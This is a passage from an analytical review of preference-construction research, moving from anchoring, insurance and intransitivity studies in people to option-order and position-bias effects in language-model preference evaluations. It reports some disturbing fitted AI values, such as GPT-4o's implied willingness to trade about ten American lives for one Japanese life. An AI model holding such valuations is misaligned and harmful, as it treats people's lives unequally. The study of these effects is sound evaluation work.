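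These results favor the view that preferences are constructed, though a defender of stable preferences could say that people who see a single case are guessing what a normal award is. Sunstein and colleagues regard comparing cases as an improvement, but they warn that the choice of comparison can push the answer in either direction, so comparing may not reveal what people really think. For example, the deaths of buffaloes seem a small matter next to human deaths and a large one next to injured plants.

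This problem affects a forced choice between hens and money less than it affects ratings or prices, because the respondent always sees both options. It would fully affect a study that merged ratings of hens from one survey with ratings of money from another. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes two studies that found the same problem with quantities. In one, people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. In the other, on household goods such as toilet paper and tuna, the price gap between a small and a large quantity was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both as when different people priced each.

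### An arbitrary starting point

Ariely and colleagues showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy one. The table gives the average maximum price for five of the products.

| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of numbers | Students with the highest fifth |
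|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Students with high numbers offered two to three and a half times as much as those with low numbers. Yet over 95% of all students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. A researcher who saw only one group would find its prices sensible and might mistake them for fixed values.

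The order is less consistent across categories. In the table, the chocolates are worth more than both the trackball and the average wine in the left column, but less than both in the right. With only 11 students in each fifth, these switches may be due to chance. But within computer accessories and within wines, the average prices keep the same order in all five groups.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person has a range of acceptable prices for a product rather than a single one. Someone might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine. They can easily refuse a price of $40, but $25 falls inside the range, so they have to settle on an answer somehow. That answer becomes a precedent, and if they agree to pay $25 for the average wine, they will want to pay at least as much for the rare one.

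One objection is that the students did not know how much they would enjoy the products. The remaining experiments therefore used unpleasant experiences that people could sample beforehand. In one, 132 participants heard a 30-second scream through headphones. Some were asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear further sounds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. The gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, in similar proportions.

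That experiment controlled for question order by having some people price the sounds from shortest to longest and others from longest to shortest. Another version, in which 90 students priced sounds ten times as long, shows how much the order can matter.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest sound first | Average price, longest sound first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
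| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Within each column, prices rise with the length of the noise, but people in the first column wanted more for five minutes than people in the second wanted for ten. Averaged across the columns, the price for the longest noise is 2.1 times the price for the shortest. The ratio is only 1.4 when each person's first answer alone is counted, so much of the apparent sensitivity to length came from people adjusting their later prices to fit their first one.

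These experiments suggest that people construct their preferences, at least when stating them as amounts of money. The effect of a social security number cannot come from information about the sound, because the number contains none. Such information also fails to explain another experiment, in which people considered three sounds with suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three amounts, but people who started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who started at 10.

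The starting number did not seem to change how unpleasant people found the noise. When the 90 students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, its rank was unrelated to their social security number. In another experiment, people chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of the people whose suggested payments had risen, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of those whose payments had fallen. With only 44 participants, the standard error of that difference is about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

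The final experiment did produce an effect without money. In it, 59 people chose between enduring the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Half first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a medium-sized drink, and half considered three minutes. They then made a series of choices between drinks of fixed size and noises of increasing length. On average, the first group accepted up to 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink, and the second group up to 162. If the noise lasted two minutes, a typical member of the first group would therefore choose the drink, while one from the second would choose the noise.

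This comes close to a topic-dependent preference, because an irrelevant earlier question changed the choice. Everyone saw the lengths in ascending order, so a habit tied to that order could have affected the groups' averages but would not easily explain the difference between them. The earlier question mattered only within a range, since hardly anyone would be unsure how to choose between a large drink and a second of noise.

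In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the scream and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The original experiments still show that orderly answers need not come from fixed values, but they are a poor guide to how much a typical answer will change.

### Attitudes to risk in real decisions

Laboratory noises are unfamiliar, and people may have firmer preferences about decisions that affect their own finances. Economists can test this with insurance choices by comparing how cautious the same person is about different kinds of loss.

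Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (*How General Are Risk Preferences?*, 2012) studied just under 13,000 employees of the aluminum company Alcoa. Each employee made six choices, five about insurance (health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability) and one about how to invest a retirement account. Alcoa had introduced new benefit options in 2004, so many employees had to make new choices instead of keeping their old ones.

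The researchers first found that employees who took less risk than their colleagues in one area generally did so in others. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic facts did. Retirement investments were much less closely related to insurance choices, although the link was stronger among employees who were older, better paid or more experienced at the firm.

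Next, they estimated that just over 30% of employees could have made all six choices with a single attitude to risk. Some of those employees may have fitted this pattern by chance, and some of the others may have had a single attitude to risk but mistaken beliefs about one kind of loss.

The estimate also relies on a generous definition of consistency. Einav and colleagues compare people's ranks and allow the general level of caution to differ between areas, as long as it differs by the same amount for everyone. If all employees were twice as cautious about their teeth as about their retirement savings, they could still count as consistent. Comparing ranks has the advantage of needing no particular theory of how people form expectations. It requires only that other influences on choices in an area leave the employees in the same order.

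Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, used a stricter test, which requires households to be equally cautious across contexts. They looked at the deductibles (the part of each claim that the household pays itself) that households chose for home and car insurance. They rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences and found that many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

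Their test assumes that households are "objective expected utility maximizers", meaning that they know the true chances of a claim and weigh outcomes by those chances. Suppose a household can lower its deductible by $250 for $20 a year on its home, where the chance of a claim is 5%, or for $30 a year on its car, where the chance is 10%. The lower deductible saves an average of $12.50 a year for the home and $25 for the car. If the household buys it only for the home, it seems cautious about its home but not its car. But if it wrongly believes that the chance of a home claim is also 10%, it expects to save $25 on either. It could then pay $20 and refuse to pay $30 with the same attitude to risk in both choices, even if it didn't dislike risk at all.

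Allowing people to weigh probabilities differently can have a similar effect. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) use a model that includes several alternatives to expected utility. They assume that each household's risk preferences are stable across three kinds of insurance, and use this assumption to narrow down what those preferences are. A household that looks inconsistent under expected utility may fit one of the alternatives. But a more flexible model will fit more households whether or not their preferences are stable, so a good fit is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem.

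Coherence also depends on how similar the stakes are. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductible choices with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking of households from most to least cautious was stable when the stakes were similar, but not when they were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

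The Alcoa study favors a stable attitude to risk with a large component specific to each decision. The home and car study is hard to count for or against a stable attitude, because it cannot separate changing preferences from mistaken beliefs. Both studies use records of real decisions, so no researcher varied the order in which people saw the plans. The order could therefore make people look more consistent than they are. If every form listed plans from least to most coverage, an employee who always ticked the first box would appear to take risks in every area.

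### Repeated choices between gambles

The evidence so far concerns amounts and levels of caution, which can shift without any cycle in a person's choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for cycles directly, using five gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
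| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each chance of winning as a shaded part of a disk, without numbers, so the difference between neighboring gambles was hard to see. Tversky predicted that some people would ignore this difference and choose the larger prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. He predicted that the same people would choose e over a, where the difference in chances is obvious, which would make their preferences cyclic.

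He screened 18 students, picked the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the majority choices formed the predicted cycle. Because he selected them, the result shows that such cycles may occur but not how common they are. Even their occurrence is open to question, because when Iverson and Falmagne reanalyzed the data in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test, only one of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity (the requirement that majorities do not cycle) by more than chance could explain.

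Position bias probably didn't cause the cycle, because it would have had to favor the larger prize in all four neighboring pairs and the better chance of winning when people chose between a and e. Tversky also mixed in other gambles, which made it harder for people to remember and repeat their earlier answers.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to the reasoning as well as the statistics. A person who chooses a over b on 14 of 20 occasions has changed their mind, or made a mistake, several times. Regenwetter and colleagues propose that the person has a complete and transitive ranking at each moment, but that the ranking varies. The shares of choices then come from a mixture of rankings, so majority choices can form a cycle even though no single ranking does, as with the earlier cycle pooled from three settings.

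Such a mixture has to satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

Here P(x, y) is the share of choices in which x beats y. Since P(x, z) equals 1 − P(z, x), this inequality restates the earlier limit of 2 on the sum of three shares that form a cycle. Five gambles give 20 such inequalities. Some mixture of the 120 possible rankings produces exactly the given shares if and only if all 20 hold. With six or more options, further conditions are needed.

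The inequalities allow strong cycles. Suppose a person is equally likely to have any of the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd. They will choose a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e and e over a, each 80% of the time. The majority choices form Tversky's cycle, although the person has a transitive ranking at every moment.

Regenwetter and colleagues reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and concluded that many of the supposed violations were consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings. In their own new experiment, 18 people chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in several sets of five. Very few participants violated the inequalities significantly.

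Michael Birnbaum objects that the test looks only at each pair's overall share and assumes that each choice comes from an independently drawn ranking. The shares can be misleading if people hold one set of preferences for a while and then switch. For example, someone who follows a cycle in half of the sessions and the reverse cycle in the other half will choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass every test without ever having a transitive ranking. When Birnbaum reanalyzed the new data in 2012, eight of the 18 participants showed signs that their choices were not independent. But he does not conclude that cycles are common. In experiments with Gutierrez in 2007, he found that few people repeated the intransitive pattern Tversky had predicted.

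With only 20 choices per pair, the test can also miss real cycles. The three shares of 75% in the earlier cycle add up to 0.25 more than the limit, but the standard error of their total would be 0.17. The excess would be only 1.5 standard errors, so the test would often miss it.

Some of the rankings that the model allows are psychologically odd. Someone with the ranking cdeab likes c best but prefers a to b, although b lies between a and c on both prize and chance. Suppose instead that a person maximizes expected utility and values a prize of x dollars at x to the power r, and that only r varies. Each ranking then has a favorite gamble, and the gambles on either side rank lower the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities over rankings of this kind never cycle, apart from complications with ties. So a well-established cycle in Tversky's gambles would rule out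 this simple account of changing tastes, even if another mixture of rankings could explain it.

These repeated choices are better explained by transitive preferences that vary than by cyclic ones. They don't show that a person has a single utility ordering, because the inequalities also hold for an equal mixture of all 120 rankings, where every choice is 50-50. They also don't show whether the ranking existed before the question, since a person could construct a transitive ranking each time they are asked.

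### Built during the question or measured with error

Coherence alone doesn't show that choices reflect underlying preferences. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers every earlier choice and accepts transitivity will never violate it, even if the first choice was arbitrary. Better evidence comes from varying something irrelevant and checking whether the answers change, or from correcting for beliefs and noise and checking whether the conflicts between answers disappear.

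The view that preferences are constructed does well on the first test when people put a price on something or set a punishment in dollars. Prices can follow a person's social security number, which would not happen if people had fixed preferences with random noise. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely and colleagues present three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it, and so had no stable price for a survey to measure.

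The second test is harder to apply because few of these studies measured what people believed. An economist could ask households how likely they think a claim is, or tell them the true figure before they choose. If their home and car insurance choices then agreed, beliefs would explain the conflict; otherwise, their preferences would probably differ between the two. Without such a check, a conflict between two kinds of insurance is only weak evidence against a single attitude to risk.

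According to Hoeffler and Ariely, most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when a subject is new to them. The stronger link between insurance and retirement choices among experienced employees fits this. But experience may stabilize an answer without making it less arbitrary. Nine rounds of the same noise did not bring the two groups' prices together. When people bid against each other for payment to listen, the bids within each group converged on a price that still depended on the number the group had started from.

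The order of options within a topic was more stable than the rate of exchange between topics. People with very different social security numbers agreed that the rare wine was better than the average one, but not on how many dollars either was worth. This would be expected if people have firm preferences between options that differ in one obvious respect, but only a rough range for trades between unlike goods. People will still answer a forced choice that falls inside that range, and an earlier question can influence their answer.

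## Language models: what option-order effects mean

Unlike a person, a language model that gets each question in a new conversation can't remember its earlier answers, so researchers can test a single model on thousands of pairs of options, in both orders and many times. For some pairs, many models choose the same letter even when the options are swapped. Researchers disagree about whether this means that the model is indifferent, that position outweighs a real preference, or that the model isn't comparing the options at all.

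### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events. In some, the model receives a kayak or $500,000. In others, global poverty falls by 10%, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AIs. The researchers presented two outcomes at a time, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times, swapped the options, and averaged the choices.

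Because the 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected a sample to ask about. It started with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted Thurstone's model to the answers. In each later round, it added new pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far, then fitted the model again. Mazeika and colleagues report that this method predicts choices better than random sampling does with the same number of questions. But it also makes close pairs more common in the sample than in the full list. Position bias has the most influence on close pairs, so locks are probably more common in the sample than in the full list as well.

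Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, were more decisive, meaning that their averaged choices were further from 50%. They also had fewer cycles, with the rate falling below 1% in the largest models. For these higher-scoring models, the fitted utilities were better at predicting which option a model would favor in pairs left out of the fit.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and three other results supported this. In larger models, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity estimated its utilities almost as well as fitting them to its choices did. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with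 the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Other researchers have challenged the fitted utilities, but the trend with model size can also be questioned on simpler grounds. Mazeika and colleagues say that order effects become rarer in larger models. A fall in position bias would make a model look more decisive and more transitive even if its preferences stayed the same. Suppose a respondent prefers x to y and y to z by 2 log-odds each, and therefore x to z by 4. The table shows what counterbalanced answers would look like at different levels of bias if the winner of each pair were drawn at random in proportion to the options' shares averaged over both orders.

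| Bias b | Average share for the preferred option | Chance that the three winners form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 3% |
| 3 | 71% | 17% |
| 5 | 56% | 24% |

Answering by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so a respondent with a bias of 5 looks almost random. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore be a decline in position bias. This doesn't undermine the results for the largest models, because answers with so few cycles must be close to a single ranking, at least in the setting tested.

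### The indifference hypothesis

Position bias in language models was well known before this work. As Won and colleagues recount, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner showed in 2023 that randomizing the order of the options moved models' answers to survey questions towards an even split. This suggested that much of the apparent difference between models' opinions came from differences in position bias.

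Mazeika and colleagues propose a more favorable interpretation. A model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has to choose a letter, and it may have learned to choose the same one every time. If so, averaging over the two orders correctly turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. On pairs where the models had no clear preference, they found that GPT-4o often leaned towards A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards B. Each model leaned the same way across these pairs, as it would if it had one fixed way of settling ties.

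Their main evidence is that utilities fit the choices much better when the choices are averaged over both orders. They call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way to express neutrality. But averaging would also greatly improve the fit for a respondent with real preferences and a strong position bias.

The earlier respondent prefers the hens to the money by 1 and has a bias of 3. If a researcher asks about such a pair ten times in one randomly chosen order, the option listed first will almost always win, so the result will favor the preferred option only about half the time. If the researcher asks ten times in each order and adds up the answers, the hens will lead 65% of the time, tie 30% and trail 5%. Utilities will predict these totals much better than they predict the answers from one order, although the respondent was never indifferent.

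A utility model can fit well even if the respondent never reads the options. If the respondent always answers "A", every share averaged over the two orders is 50%, and a model that gives all outcomes the same utility matches those shares perfectly. The improvement in fit is a good reason to average over orders, but it can't show why the order mattered.

The other evidence is an example in which GPT-4o, asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000, so it was comparing the options, at least when the difference was large. If the utility of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, as in the exchange-rate curves, and the model has a constant bias towards A, it will answer "A" in both orders over a range of amounts around the value it places on the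 car. Under these assumptions, the three results are compatible with any value between about $1,730 and $5,480.

Raising the money only slightly, to $3,100, would better test whether the model was just breaking a tie. If it kept answering "A", it might have a large bias, or it might have no settled preference between cars and sums of that size. Unlike indifference, such a gap in its preferences could remain after a small improvement to one option.

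If the model is indifferent, the two outcomes should have the same utility. If the lock hides a preference, their utilities should be further apart than estimated, because averaging has shrunk the gap.

Mazeika and colleagues also replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This is reassuring about the utilities, but they were fitted to answers averaged over both orders, so the result doesn't show whether the order bias changed with the labels.

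### Choosing between identical options

One way to test the indifference hypothesis is to offer a model two options between which it must be indifferent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this with financial portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They asked 12 models to choose between two portfolios by answering with a single letter. In 170 of the pairs, the two portfolios were identical.

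They could read the probability of each letter directly for the seven models with public weights, and mostly estimated it from repeated answers for the other five. Their score is 1 if a model gives both letters equal probability and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The score can be converted into the average share of choices that went to whichever letter the model favored in each pair.

| Model | Score on identical options | Share for the favored letter |
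|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 58% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 87% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | over 99% |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | over 99% |

Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, so most of these models do lock when the options are equal, as hypothesized. The result doesn't support the hypothesis's other claim, that a model which locks must be indifferent. The smaller Llama and Gemma 2, however, settle ties almost at random.

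The experiment always labeled the first option A, and six of the seven open-weight models favored that option to some degree. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen labels, and the results did not meaningfully change, which suggests that these models were responding more to position than to the letter. Earlier experiments on older models had pointed to letters as the main cause.

The hypothesis would be much stronger if the bias disappeared as soon as the options differed. Buchanan and Foster say in one passage that models show the bias only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and in another that it emerges among nearly identical options. Either pattern would suggest a rule for breaking ties. But a bias of constant size in log-odds would also affect choices most when the options are almost equally preferred, so the size of the bias has to be compared with that of the preferences.

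Qwen 3 (14B)'s score on identical options implies an average bias of at least 7.6 in log-odds. According to its fitted utilities, raising a portfolio's return from 5% to 15% with no change in risk is worth only about 5.9. If the bias were the same for all pairs, the model would usually choose a 5% return over a 15% return at the same risk when the worse portfolio came first. For the bias to affect only ties, it would have to shrink rapidly as the portfolios became less alike.

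All 12 models had perfect scores on a test of whether they prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Buchanan and Foster calculated those scores after averaging the log-odds over both orders, which removes any bias that is the same in the two orders of a pair. A model could therefore pass while choosing the worse portfolio whenever it came first, so the scores don't rule out a constant bias of this size. Reporting choices between clearly unequal portfolios separately for each order would distinguish a tie-breaking rule from a constant bias.

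Their results show that strong position bias can exist alongside orderly preferences. After the correction, GPT-4o's choices contained no cycles among the sets of three portfolios they tested. They also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original two, and measured how much this changed the odds between those two. Across the 12 models in their table, the correlation between position bias and this effect is only about 0.24, although they say that models with more position bias were also more affected by the extra option. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the strongest possible position bias on identical options but was among the models least affected by the extra one, while Gemma 2 showed the opposite pattern.

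Training can also change the bias without changing the preference. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) to be almost neutral about risk, and both reached the intended attitude. One version still chose the first of two identical portfolios 57% of the time. The other did so 50% of the time, after training that also penalized it for treating identical options differently or changing its choice when the options swapped places. The training differed in other ways too, including the amount of data, but the comparison shows that two models can have nearly the same fitted preference and break ties differently.

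### Locks that depend on how the model is accessed

If a lock reflects indifference, it should persist as long as the model remains indifferent. Won and colleagues measured locks in nine models from five companies and found that a lock could depend on the software used to reach the model.

They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean that no law or rule could settle. Each was a choice between two values, such as candor and care or tradition and innovation. Each model answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with each arrangement of the labels. A dilemma counted as locked if the model chose the same letter in most of its answers under each arrangement. On a dilemma between fairness and the greatest overall benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times.

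The researchers then retested three of the models under two other conditions. In the first condition, they had reached the two Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own instructions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through a program that left it little room to reason. In the second, they sent the questions directly to the company's programming interface (API), and in the third they also let the model reason before answering. The table gives the share of dilemmas that were locked and, in brackets, the firmness score described earlier, where 1 means that the model always chose the same side of each dilemma.

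| Model | Original program | Direct, without reasoning | Direct, with reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.22 (0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 (0.48) | 0.28 (0.79) | 0.17 (0.67) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 (0.06) | not available | 0.22 (0.63) |

If a model chose by coin toss, about six of the 18 dilemmas would look locked, based on the share of 0.339 calculated earlier. DeepSeek had far more, with all 18 locked. Opus had 11, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. Sonnet had nine, which Won and colleagues accept could be chance.

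The later figures for Opus are seven locks and then four. Neither is clearly above the number expected from coin tosses, but that doesn't prove that the locks had disappeared. That number is calculated as if the model were undecided about every dilemma, and a firmness score of 0.66 shows that Opus wasn't. If only six of the dilemmas were toss-ups, chance would produce about two locks. The drop from seven locks to four, or from 0.39 to 0.22, is a change of only three dilemmas. Counting even splits between the letters as locks would make the figures 0.44 and 0.28.

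For Opus, the larger fall in locking came between the first two conditions, neither of which involved reasoning, so reasoning can't explain all of it. Even when Won and colleagues allowed Opus to reason and set its effort to the maximum, it reasoned on only 127 of 720 questions, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. They also tested Claude Opus 5 at five levels of effort. It reasoned more often at the higher levels, but it was never locked on more than one dilemma at any level, so this test could hardly have shown whether reasoning removes locks.

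Instructions from the program are another possible cause. Adding a typical set of instructions for an AI agent to direct questions changed Opus's choice shares by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by 13. But this didn't bring Opus's answers any closer to those it gave through Anthropic's program, so the cause of that difference remains unknown.

This counts against the indifference hypothesis but does not refute it. A defender could say that Opus was indifferent on the locked dilemmas in one program but had preferences when questioned directly. Indifference would then depend on the setting, and a lock in one program would not be a fact about the model in general. Alternatively, the lock may have concealed a preference or prevented the model from comparing the options. Won and colleagues take a view of this kind and call a locked answer an invalid reading of the model's values.

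They argue that a model has no single set of true values to recover, because what it chooses depends partly on how researchers ask. So they don't claim that its answers with reasoning allowed are its true values. They also don't claim that the program changes a model's values, and they don't estimate how many people use models with reasoning turned off.

### Why the correlation is so strong

Across the nine models, the correlation between the share of locked dilemmas and the firmness score was −0.986. Won and colleagues point out that most of this correlation follows from how they defined the two measures rather than from how the models behave.

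Suppose a model answers "A" with frequency p when one side of a dilemma is labeled "A", and with frequency q when the other side is. The dilemma's firmness score is the absolute difference between p and q. If the dilemma is locked, p and q are either both above one half or both below it, so the score can't exceed one half, and in practice it is usually much lower. Locked dilemmas therefore have low scores by definition, and a model with many of them must have a low average.

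In the original program, for example, Opus's overall firmness score of 0.34 is the weighted average of 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. If every model scored near zero on locked dilemmas and similarly on the rest, the nine models would lie almost on a straight line whatever their values were. The correlation is still −0.966 without DeepSeek, the most extreme model, but this is no extra evidence about the models, because the definitions constrain the other eight in the same way.

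The scores on the dilemmas that were not locked are more informative.

| Model | Locked dilemmas | Firmness on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

Sonnet's low overall score was therefore due to the dilemmas on which it appeared locked, while Opus was also less firm on the others. These figures are still not directly comparable, because each model's average covers a different set of dilemmas, and a model probably had its strongest preferences on the dilemmas where it did not appear locked.

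### Does the bias depend on the topic?

A model can be locked on one dilemma and not on another, as Opus was. This could happen because position bias depends on the subject of the options, or because the bias is constant and the model's preference between the options is weaker in some dilemmas than in others.

Suppose a model has a bias of 2 in log-odds towards the first option on every subject. Its preference between any two sums of money has a strength of 4 on the same scale, and its preference between any two numbers of hens has a strength of 1. Averaged over both orders, it will choose the first option 56% of the time for money and 84% of the time for hens. It will tend to choose the first option in both orders for every pair about hens, but for no pair about money. A researcher who compared these percentages would wrongly conclude that the bias was much stronger for hens.

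Won and colleagues gave Opus and Haiku eight choices on matters of taste, between things like names for a café, pairs of colors and melodies. Opus's firmness score was 0.03, down from 0.34 on the dilemmas, and Haiku's was 0.53, down from 0.77. The models may have had weaker preferences about taste, more position bias, or both. Won and colleagues didn't measure locks on these questions, and they accept that Opus's score could reflect either indifference or a lock.

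The direction of the bias may vary less than its effects. Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes on subjects as different as politics, personal possessions and the rights of AIs, and each of the two models they examined favoured one letter across the pairs they chose, on which it had no clear preference. They displayed only five of these pairs for each model, along with an average. This is some evidence that each model has a general bias towards one letter, but it can't show that the bias is equally strong on every subject.

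The wording of the question can also change the bias. Buchanan and Foster repeated their test of identical portfolios with three versions of the question. Qwen 3 (8B) chose its favored letter 99% of the time with the main version, and 94% of the time with a version that said "comparing" and "select" instead of "options" and "choose". In log-odds, the bias calculated from the average scores fell from about 4.9 to about 2.7, although the subject and the portfolios were the same. If small changes in wording can have this much effect, a difference in bias between a study of money and a study of animals is weak evidence that the topic matters.

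A researcher could separate these causes by asking a model to choose between identical options, such as $1,000 and $1,000 or 100 hens and 100 hens, with the same wording around every pair. The preference between identical options is zero, so if the log-odds of choosing the first option differed between topics, the bias would differ too. The researcher would still need to check the result on pairs that are close but not identical, since a model may recognize that the options are identical and treat the question as a formality.

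Even this test would miss a difference in the average bonuses discussed earlier, because when both options are about the same topic, they get the same topic bonus, and it cancels out.

These three studies show that the effect of position differs from one question to another, which is enough to distort comparisons of preference strength between topics. They don't show that the topic causes the difference, because none of them varied the topic while controlling for both wording and closeness.

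### When the model declines to choose

Forced choice may itself create some of the locks. According to Won and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave substantially different answers about values when they didn't have to pick from a list. Won and colleagues offered no neutral answer in their own study, but some models still declined to choose.

When questioned directly and not allowed to reason, Opus refused to give a letter 74 times out of 720. The reasons it gave were that a single letter would distort a judgment that depended on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make. It never refused when questioned through Anthropic's command-line program. In a separate run of direct questions it refused 85 times, and adding the instructions for an AI agent reduced this to zero. A clear set of choices from one setup can therefore include answers that the model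 would have declined to give in another.

Refusals miscounted as choices can make a dilemma look locked, as happened with Haiku on a dilemma about pleasure and discipline. Haiku refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers, but the researchers' software originally counted the first A or B it found anywhere in a reply, even in a sentence explaining that Haiku could not reduce the choice to A or B. When the researchers counted only replies that began with A or B, this dilemma no longer counted as locked, and a different one became Haiku's only locked dilemma.

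Someone who refuses to choose may still have a preference. They may have a strong view but say that the decision belongs to another person, or they may say that the answer depends on the details and have a different preference for each set of details. Neutral answer options would need to distinguish refusal from indifference, for example by including both "the two are equally good" and "I can't compare them".

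With those answers available, the indifference hypothesis makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how well utilities fit. Models should choose "equally good" on the pairs where they would otherwise lock, and rarely on other pairs. They should stop choosing it when one of the two options is made slightly better. The position of the neutral answers would also need to vary, because if one always came last, a model that always chooses the last answer would appear indifferent about everything.

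## Language models: the same options in different settings

Won and colleagues found that a model's choices could depend on the program they used to access it. In most uses, a model also makes a choice as part of a task, such as writing an article or essay.

### One choice, five writing tasks

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's choices change with the task it is given. They presented five models (two sizes of Llama, Qwen 3, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) with the same options in five settings. In the "neutral" setting, the model answered a plain question. In the others, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The researchers named the task in a line at the top of the prompt and, in a line after the options, told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (several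 hundred words) before choosing. This goes further than the check by Mazeika and colleagues, who only put unrelated text before the question.

The first experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four were matters of opinion, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, have standard measures. In every setting, each model received all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in each order. This experiment and a second one on utilities produced over 1.2 million choices.

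Trhlik and colleagues then kept a choice only if the model picked the same country in both orders. Under the log-odds model, with a preference of d and a bias of b, this removes a shared position bias completely. The odds of choosing the hens both times, against the money both times, are

e^(d + b) × e^(d − b) = e^(2d)

and b disappears. In exchange, the apparent gap doubles and the researcher loses data. With a preference of 1 and a bias of 3, only 13% of the pairs of answers would survive, and the hens would win 88% of those. Like averaging, the filter leaves in any average bonus that belongs to an option.

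About 80% of the answers stayed the same, but the share depended on the setting. The percentages are the published counts divided by the number of questions.

| Model | Neutral | News | Reddit | School | Vlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 79% | 74% | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 84% | 83% | 79% | 82% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 79% | 69% | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 76% | 73% | 70% | 75% | 74% |
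| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 89% | 72% | 89% | 90% |

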